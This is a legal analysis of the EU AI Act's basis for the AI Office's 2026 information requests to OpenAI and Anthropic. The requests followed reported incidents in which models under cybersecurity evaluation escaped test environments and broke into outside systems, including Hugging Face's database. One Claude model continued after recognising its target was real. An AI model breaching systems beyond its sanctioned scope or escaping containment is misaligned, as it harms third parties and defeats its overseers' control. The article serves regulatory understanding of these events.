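# The legal basis for the EU AI Office's October 2026 information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

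## The incidents and the part of the AI Act that applies to the most powerful models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One part of it applies to the companies that make the most capable AI models, and the European Commission supervises those companies through a department called the AI Office. In October 2026 it became public that the AI Office had begun sending such companies formal requests for information. The report that named two recipients, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), appeared on 14 October: the EU was investigating the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. (An agent is a model running inside software that lets it take many actions in a row without a person directing each one.)

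On the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, confirmed in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information. She named no company (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests are therefore officially confirmed, but the names of the two recipients and the link to the hacking incidents come from press reports.

Article 91 of the Act, which is broadly worded, lets the Commission request information. The Commission is most likely checking compliance with Article 55, which sets duties for the makers of the most powerful models. This is an inference from the subjects Virkkunen listed, since neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published the requests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Article 55 duties apply to a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act excludes some research and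 development that takes place before a model goes on the market.

### The two sets of incidents

Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its internal systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that the company could tell an autonomous agent had run the attack but did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. During an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities, they had left a closed test environment and taken the solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI had run the evaluation with weaker safeguards than its products have, to measure the most the models could do.

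The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI at first called "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release, and said it had since deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that the models had got into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and that it had found a few more such accounts in connection with other evaluations. It reported nothing else of comparable severity or scale.

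The date of the intrusion itself is less well documented. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, dates the first escape attempts to 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. It adds that OpenAI "supposedly" did not realise what had happened until the FBI called on 18 or 19 July, whereas OpenAI says its own security team discovered the anomalous activity. A forum post is weak evidence, and the two accounts may be compatible, since a team can notice odd behaviour on its network before it knows whom that behaviour has harmed. The date OpenAI learned of the incident matters because a company cannot report an incident before it knows of it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI did tell the AI Office as well as the public.

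OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Anthropic found six evaluation runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of them affected the same one. The earliest incidents dated from April.

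Constantin writes of "an Anthropic model", but there were three, one for each organisation: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research test model. Anthropic had told all of them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Through a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, this was untrue. The models reacted differently as signs mounted that their targets were real:

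- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, the most serious impact that Anthropic identified.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet and then talked itself out of the suspicion.
- The internal test model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues something other than what its makers want. It also stresses that the Claude models used a connection people had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

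The legal question depends largely on whether each model had been released. Each company's incidents involved at least one model with a product name and one that existed only inside the company. OpenAI's contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model implies that Sol was already out by 21 July. Anthropic had published a system card, a developer's safety report on a model, for Mythos 5 by the time of its disclosure. Neither fact proves that the model was available in the EU on the day of the test. It is quite possible that the Act covers one model in an incident but not another used in the same evaluation.

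### Which companies and models the law covers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are obvious examples. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that, in practice, it counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication, and the total measures how much computation went into training. The dispute about testing starts from an exception at the end of the legal definition, which covers models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the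 market.

A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The rules apply to providers based inside or outside the EU, as the European Commission confirms in its published answers on the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer models to European customers, so neither could easily argue that it is not a provider, though either might have a stronger argument about a particular model it never released.

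The Act sets apart general-purpose models with systemic risk. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives more concrete examples: cyber offence, loss of control over AI, manipulation that harms people, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's servers bears on both loss of control and cyber offence, so it is unsurprising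 that the Commission would treat the summer's events as a matter for this part of the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk class. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

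Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's working threshold for general-purpose models. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and a model trained with less computation can still qualify on its capabilities. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 figure and can change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Act authorises it to adopt.

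The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models are likely to fall into this class, though this is again an inference. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, and those providers presumably include the developers of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. The internal prototypes are harder to classify. OpenAI described its prototype as more capable than Sol, so it would be capable enough for the class if Sol is, but a model must count as a general-purpose model under Article 3 before it can be classified under Article 51.

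### Duties since August 2025, powers since August 2026

The duties of model providers began to apply a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. In Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the original provision, the general starting date is 2 August 2026, but Chapter V, which contains the duties, applies from 2 August 2025. The chapter on penalties also applies from the earlier date, except for Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's supervisory powers over those providers, Articles 88 to 94, are in Chapter IX, which has no early start and therefore applies from 2 August 2026.

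In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a measure to simplify the rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

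On the side of the duties, Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. It requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 54 obliges providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. For models with systemic risk, paragraph 1 of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* adds four further duties:

- (a) evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
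- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Point (a) requires providers to test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, and the models got into other companies' systems during such tests. A provider can fairly argue that it was doing the kind of testing the law requires. The Commission can fairly reply that a duty to look for risks does not permit providers to create them, and that points (b) and (d) apply as well.

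The powers belong to the Commission, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The powers listed in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* include requesting information, gaining access to models, ordering providers to reduce risks, imposing fines and withdrawing a model from the market. During the first year the AI Office had none of these powers and relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explained their practices and the office suggested improvements. The Commission still describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. If Euronews is right, this was such a case, because both companies had already handed over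 documents voluntarily and the AI Office had found them insufficient.

All the known incidents fall within that first year. The attack on Hugging Face took place before 16 July 2026, and Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity evaluations by 23 July, more than a week before the Commission could use its powers. The duties were already binding at the time, if they covered the models in question. The timing does not seem to weaken the requests, because the European Commission's *Article 91* allows it to demand any information it needs to assess a provider's compliance with the Act and sets no cut-off for when the conduct took place. A company could more easily contest a fine for the same conduct, on the grounds that it acted before the Commission had the power to fine it.

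Article 111(3) gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. This extension is unlikely to help OpenAI or Anthropic here. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are all recent, and the internal models do not qualify because the extension covers only models already on the market. A provider might argue that a recent model is only an updated version of one it sold before the cut-off. Whether that would succeed depends on when an update counts as a new model, and nothing public suggests that either company has made this argument.

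### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and does not specify how often to evaluate a model or how strong its security has to be. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with companies and other interested parties, and it came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

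Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to sign. Meta declined. The Commission's list of signatories shows OpenAI and Anthropic without any restriction, meaning they signed all three chapters. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

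Even though OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, if either departed from it, the Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the Act before fining it for failing in its duties under Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Providers that have not signed must demonstrate compliance by other means and explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code.

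According to the same FAQ, companies that did not sign the Code might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they work. Yet both companies that Euronews named as recipients had signed in full. The Commission had promised signatories more trust, but had never promised to exempt them from requests. It had also said that, at the start, the AI Office would presume good faith if a signatory had not yet put every commitment into practice, and would help it do so. The Commission justified this leniency by how recently the Code had been published. That reason is weaker for tests in the spring and summer of 2026, when the Code had been public for at least nine months.

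## What the Commission asked for and the power it used

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It had known of both companies' incidents since July. In a report from the end of that month, carried by Euronext, officials told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before disclosing the incidents publicly. One official said the companies were still sending information and the Commission would see "if we need to follow up more formally".

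### The August requests

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the most direct account of the letters. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler is well placed to know, but Prighter has some interest in presenting the letters as demanding because it helps companies deal with the AI Office.

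Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies across the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with Virkkunen, gives the same figure for the companies that had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The questions about security presumably went to a smaller group. Virkkunen confirmed only that this group included some developers of the "most advanced" models.

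She described three topics to Euractiv:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know whether the companies had good cybersecurity and good physical protection for the infrastructure their models run on. Virkkunen said the main concern was to prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company.
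- **Monitoring.** It asked how developers watch the use of a model once the public has access to it.

All three topics concern a company's standing practices, and none of them refers to a particular incident.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the August letters. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request did not concern every provider, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed officials on their incidents only weeks before, so they may have been among the companies she meant. But it would be odd for a request aimed at the most advanced models to leave out two of the leading developers. Neither company immediately replied when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

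### What Virkkunen disclosed in October

On 9 October Virkkunen was more specific. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), a fuller version, reported that Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa this in an interview and said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests too.

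Euronews, whose report came five days later, is therefore not the only source for the companies' names, even though Virkkunen left them out of her Dublin speech. A Commission spokesperson has since confirmed them, telling Bloomberg that the Commission was assessing "the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

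Also on 9 October, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which people lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. Constantin reports that Virkkunen said in her opening remarks that the requests covered three topics, the first of which was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission published the two speeches under the numbers 26/2148 and 26/2150.

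She had given Euractiv the same three topics in August, so both speeches may simply describe the August letters. However, in August she said the security questions were about preventing theft of the models, whereas in October she spoke of keeping the models inside their test environments. Perhaps the August letters covered both, and she chose the example that suited a meeting on loss of control. Or the Commission may have added new questions by October.

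### Whether there was a second round

Euronews's report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient would fit a request sent in August or in October. Later reports point more clearly to a second set of questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an article on the news site Rapporteur, according to which the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for "additional information" about the incidents. A Commission spokesperson listed the questions:

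- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

The Commission also wanted information on reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg gave a similar account, according to Stanciuc. The Commission sent both companies requests in October, and people familiar with the matter said it wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

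The Commission has almost certainly asked both companies about the incidents themselves, because its own spokesperson described the questions. These questions probably came in a new request, since they differ so much from the August topics and the word "additional" implies an earlier request. The October date is less certain. Virkkunen's remarks that month may have concerned the August letters, Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and Uuk's newsletter did not appear until 24 November. October may be only when the press learned of the requests.

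The difference matters legally because each request has its own stated purpose and deadline. If the Commission had sent only the August letters, it could hardly accuse a company of answering incompletely for not mentioning Hugging Face. But a company that left out an incident would have given an incomplete answer if a later request asked how many there had been.

### Article 91, paragraph by paragraph

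Article 91 is short, and the Digital Omnibus left its wording unchanged. The version that the European Commission publishes has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 lets the Commission ask for the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, as well as "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

The reference to documentation is easier to apply because it concerns papers a provider should already have, such as a model's technical documentation. Most of what the Commission would want to know about the summer's events is additional information, such as logs of the test runs, a timeline of who knew what and when, the instructions the models received, or Anthropic's arrangements with Irregular. No article requires a company to have prepared a file on those subjects. The Commission can still ask about them, but it has to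 be able to explain why it needs the answers.

**Paragraph 2** allows the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. The dialogue is optional, so a company cannot object that the Commission skipped it. The companies' briefings and voluntary documents seem to have amounted to something similar, but the validity of the requests does not depend on whether the AI Office called those exchanges a structured dialogue.

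**Paragraph 3** lets the Commission ask a provider for information if the scientific panel makes a "duly substantiated" request. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, which include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks.

The panel's special meeting cannot have prompted the August letters, because it took place more than six weeks after them. The panel could have prompted a later request, since it discussed the monitoring of models on 9 October and the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the same subject. This could be a coincidence, as the Commission had already put monitoring on the agenda of its dealings with providers. No public evidence shows that the panel asked for a request, so paragraph 1 remains the more likely basis.

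**Paragraph 4** sets out what every request must contain:

- its legal basis;
- its purpose;
- the information that the Commission requires;
- the period within which the provider must supply it;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

If the Commission followed the Act, it stated the legal basis and purpose of its request in each letter, so OpenAI and Anthropic already know much of what outsiders have to infer. But the Commission could have cited Article 91(1) as the legal basis and given the purpose as checking compliance with Article 55, without revealing which of the four duties in Article 55 concerns it most.

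It is unclear how precisely the Commission must state the purpose of a request. The closest guidance comes from competition law. In HeidelbergCement (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a decision ordering a cement maker to answer a very long list of questions, because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. That decision was binding and came at an advanced stage of an investigation. A court might well accept a more general explanation in the first letters sent under a new law, when the Commission may not yet suspect a particular breach. It would have less reason to accept one in a request about break-ins that both companies had publicly described months earlier.

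Paragraph 5 requires the provider or its representative to answer. If the company is from outside the EU, the Commission can therefore also turn to the representative that Article 54 requires it to appoint. Lawyers may reply on a company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

Only providers have this duty. The Commission could not use Article 91 to demand documents from Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's test environment, or to question Hugging Face as a victim. Hugging Face may be a provider of some of the models it hosts, but that would be a reason to ask about its own compliance, not OpenAI's. The Commission can invite victims to come forward but cannot use Article 91 to compel them to answer as victims, which may explain why it is asking the companies whose models broke in where in the EU the incidents had effects.

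### Whether the requests are public

Neither the Commission nor any recipient appears to have published a request from either round. Mätzler gives the title of the August letters and mentions the extra Article 55 questions. The other known details come from Virkkunen, spokespeople and anonymous sources. Article 91 does not forbid a company from publishing the letters it receives, so OpenAI or Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by releasing theirs. They may have good reasons not to, since the questions could reveal security weaknesses or suggest arguments to people who want to sue them.

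Anyone can apply for Commission documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access. The Commission may refuse if disclosure would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In competition cases, the EU courts let the Commission presume that these exceptions cover the whole file while the case is open. No court has extended that presumption to the AI Act, but the Commission could reasonably argue for it. An application is unlikely to produce the full letters while officials are still assessing the replies.

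### Simple requests and binding decisions

The title "Simple request for information" has a settled meaning elsewhere in EU law. Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's competition investigations, lets the Commission seek information "by simple request or by decision". Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives it the same choice.

A company does not have to answer a simple request under either law, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. It must answer a request made by decision, though it can challenge the decision in court. If it does not answer, the Commission can fine it and add a penalty for each day of delay. The Commission can begin with a simple request and adopt a decision if the company does not cooperate.

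Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one instrument, a request. Its fourth paragraph, which lists what a request must contain, closely follows the rules for simple requests in the two older laws. Those laws also have a paragraph on decisions, which mentions daily penalties and the right to go to court, but Article 91 has no equivalent. An Article 91 request still has some of the force of a decision, because under paragraph 5 the provider "shall supply the information requested" and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply.

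| Type of request | If the company gives a misleading answer | If the company gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request (competition law, Digital Services Act) | Possible fine | No fine |
| Decision (competition law, Digital Services Act) | Possible fine | Possible fine and daily penalties |
| Request under Article 91 of the AI Act | Possible fine | Possible fine |

Commentators have generally read the Act as allowing the Commission to act against a company solely for refusing a request. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* states that the Commission can fine a refusal "on its own", meaning without proof of any other breach. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, warns that failing to comply with a request may itself lead to enforcement.

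Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which companies are legally obliged to supply the information, but if one does not answer, the Commission can escalate by sending a new request, and the company risks a fine if it still does not answer. This procedure resembles the two steps of competition law, as does the title of the August letters. Article 91 does not require a second request, so the Act would let the Commission move faster. The most likely explanation is that the Commission has chosen to work in two steps, perhaps because its officials know the method from other fields.

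That choice could limit what the Commission can do later. If a company ignored a letter headed "Simple request for information" and the Commission fined it at once, the company could argue that, in two other EU laws, the same words mean a company can't be fined for not replying. It could add that the only fines paragraph 4 requires the letter to mention are those for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These arguments might fail, because paragraph 5 makes the duty to answer plain, but a cautious Commission would avoid the dispute by sending a second letter with an explicit warning.

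The issue is now somewhat less urgent for OpenAI and Anthropic because both have replied. The remaining issue is the quality of their answers. A company that answers nine questions out of ten has supplied incomplete information, and the Act clearly allows the Commission to fine it for that, whatever the letter was called.

The missing distinction also makes it harder to tell when a company can go to court. In competition law, a company can immediately challenge a decision requesting information, but not a simple request, which does not bind it. A request under Article 91 imposes a duty, which suggests that a company could ask the General Court to annul it. The Commission could answer that the letter is only a preparatory step and that the company can raise its objections if a fine follows. No court has ruled on this question.

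### Necessity, confidentiality and forced admissions

The main limit on the Commission's questions is the word "necessary" in paragraph 1. In competition cases, the EU courts ask whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the information would help it establish whether the suspected infringement had occurred. The test is fairly lenient because the Commission need not know in advance that a document will be useful. However, the test rules out requests with no particular purpose.

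Most of the reported questions would easily qualify as relevant to assessing compliance, because the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes that followed all bear on how a provider handles the risks of its models. The question about models becoming harder to monitor is easier to challenge. It would clearly relate to compliance if the Commission asked whether a particular model had become harder to monitor and what the company had done about it. But if the Commission asked for the companies' general views on a technical trend, they could object that it was doing research rather than assessing compliance. The Commission might then have to rely on the scientific panel's needs under paragraph 3.

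A request can also cover too much data. The Commission could plainly demand the full records of the six runs in which Anthropic found an intrusion. It would need a better reason to demand all 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. It might have one, because it cannot otherwise check Anthropic's count. But a sample, or a description of how Anthropic searched, would be less burdensome and might serve the purpose as well. Article 78 also supports a narrower request, because it requires the authorities that apply the Act to request only data that is strictly necessary.

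The rest of Article 78 mainly covers how the Commission handles information after receiving it. The Commission must protect trade secrets and source code, keep the data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. These rules do not entitle a company to withhold a document because it is confidential. They are still important here because a full answer about security would describe how a company guards its most valuable models and how its own agents got past the barriers. If that answer leaked, it could help the thieves Virkkunen said she was worried about. A company could reasonably ask to show such material to officials on its own premises or through a restricted system, but the wording of Article 91 does not give it a right to insist on this.

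Case law on self-incrimination also limits the Commission's power. In Orkem (case 374/87), a French chemicals company objected to the Commission's questions during a cartel investigation. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that the Commission may compel a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if they help to prove an infringement. It may not compel answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove it. The Court upheld the factual questions about meetings between producers but struck out those that would have made the company acknowledge taking part in a scheme to fix prices or share out sales.

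The Court based this rule on the rights of the defence, which apply across EU law, so it very probably covers the AI Act too. It may even apply more widely there. In competition law, a company can avoid incriminating itself by not replying to a simple request, so the rule matters mainly for decisions. Under Article 91, a provider must answer every request, so it should be able to rely on Orkem from the first request.

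The protection is narrower than a right to silence. The Commission may ask when OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, which safeguards the company had switched off for the test, and which accounts the models entered, but it may not ask OpenAI to confirm that its safeguards fell short of what Article 55 requires. Asking how a company has changed its practices since the incidents is less clearly permitted, since a long list of improvements may suggest that the old practices were poor. A court would most likely still allow the question because it asks for facts.

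Orkem may matter less than usual here, because both companies published detailed accounts of their incidents before any formal request arrived, so the facts are largely public. OpenAI and Anthropic can still contest how the law applies to them, and they do not have to concede that point in their answers.

### Questions about models that may fall outside the Act

Since the Act excludes some research and development, a company might refuse to answer questions about a model that was still being tested. The wording of Article 91 offers some support for a refusal, because a request goes to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the exception for research models means that OpenAI's prototype was never legally a general-purpose model, OpenAI could argue that there is no "model concerned" and therefore no duty to answer.

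This argument is weak when applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are providers whatever the status of their internal models, and paragraph 1 covers information necessary to assess the compliance "of the provider", not just of one model. Information about a prototype can be necessary for that purpose. For example, if a company tests its prototypes and its commercial models in the same environment, a flaw in that environment is relevant to both.

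OpenAI would also find it difficult to describe what GPT-5.6 Sol did without discussing the prototype, because both took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models acted in separate incidents, so it could in principle answer fully about Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and decline to discuss the internal test model. It would gain little by declining, because it has already published what that model did.

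Some questions serve only to establish whether the Act applies, such as when a company first offered a model in the EU, how much computation its training took, or what the company was using it for at the time of the test. A provider should have to answer these as well, because the Commission cannot assess compliance with a duty before it knows whether the duty exists. If a provider could refuse based on its own reading of the law, it would be deciding for itself whether the Act applies.

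The case is less clear for a company that has never placed a general-purpose model on the EU market. Such a company is not a provider, and paragraph 5 places a duty only on providers. The Commission can still write to it, and it can lawfully decline to answer if it is right about its status. If it is wrong, it may be fined solely for failing to comply with the request. A short reply explaining why it believes it is outside the Act would be much safer than silence.

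OpenAI or Anthropic can similarly protect itself by giving the Commission the facts about an unreleased model and stating in the same letter that it does not accept that the Act covers it. Under Orkem, the Commission could not require the company to concede the point.

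## Whether the Act covers models that are still being tested

A company that denies that the Act covers its unreleased model can support the denial with an argument in four steps:

1. A model does not count as a general-purpose AI model while its developer uses it for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market.
2. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before the company places the model on the market.
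3. The break-ins happened during internal tests.
4. Article 55 therefore did not apply, and neither company can have breached it through the way it ran those tests.

Step 1 comes from the definition in Article 3(63), which excludes certain models from the category of general-purpose models. Step 2 comes from Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or for its own use in the EU. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which marks every amendment, shows none to paragraph 8.

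Several other passages support the argument. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers companies that place AI systems, meaning the finished software around a model, on the market or put them into service, but it does not mention putting a model into service. The recitals in the Act's preamble explain the articles but are not binding. According to Recital 97, the duties of model providers should apply once the models are on the market. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", so a company does not lose it by planning to sell the model. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page for the general public, also states that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

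Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. In his view, lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

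In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters also concludes that Article 2(8) most likely excludes the incident from the Act, because OpenAI had not released the model and was evaluating it internally. He calls this gap structural, because developers carry out the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before it goes on sale.

This reading fits the text well for a model that its developer has never released. Its weak point is step 3, which relies on the tests having been internal, whereas the exclusions depend on whether the company had already placed the model on the market. Companies also run internal tests on models they have been selling for months.

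### Which models were already on the market

OpenAI named two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal prototype, although Küsters writes as if there had been only one, an unreleased model. If Sol was on sale in the EU on the day of the test, Article 2(8) does not exclude OpenAI's testing of it, because the testing did not take place "prior to" Sol's placement on the market. The exception in Article 3(63) would not apply to Sol either.

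The prototype seems to have played the larger part in the incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If the Act covers only Sol, the Commission would need to know what Sol did.

That may be hard to establish. Küsters, drawing on an August talk by two OpenAI employees, describes copies of the model posting working exploits on a shared message board, where other copies could pick them up. If Sol and the prototype both used the board, one may have entered a system with a method the other had found.

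Anthropic's incidents are easier to separate, because each of its three models broke into a different organisation. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the Commission needs the date of each test and the date Anthropic first offered the model in the EU. The dates for Opus 4.7 matter most, because Anthropic regards that model's intrusion as the most serious of the three.

It also matters what counts as one model, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define broadly. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's life cycle.

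On this view, OpenAI's prototype was already on the market if it came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI was selling in the EU. OpenAI's public descriptions of the prototype do not identify the run. It is also unclear which run produced Anthropic's internal test model. The Commission could resolve this by asking each company which run its model came from.

A provider could object that the Commission defines a model differently when another company modifies it. Under the guidelines, the modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. OpenAI could argue that a change of that size should also produce a new model when OpenAI modifies its own. The Commission would answer that the modification rule has a different purpose, because it determines when a second company becomes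 responsible, while the original developer is responsible from the start.

The broad view could also work against the Commission, because Article 111(3) gives older models extra time to comply. If Sol or Opus 4.7 came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale before August 2025, the company could claim that the Commission's own guidelines treat the two as a single model, so the extension still applies. The Commission would then have to explain why a prototype counts as part of the earlier model when deciding whether the Act covers it, but not when deciding whether it gets the extra time.

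### Tests that reach live systems

Article 2(8) ends with an exception to its exclusion: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." An agent that breaks into another company's servers has plainly reached the real world, so on a first reading the exception seems to apply to these incidents.

Article 3(57) makes this harder to argue. It defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For example, a hospital might try out a diagnostic tool on patients before its maker puts it on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic intended to test their models in closed environments, and nobody planned to gather data from the organisations that the models attacked.

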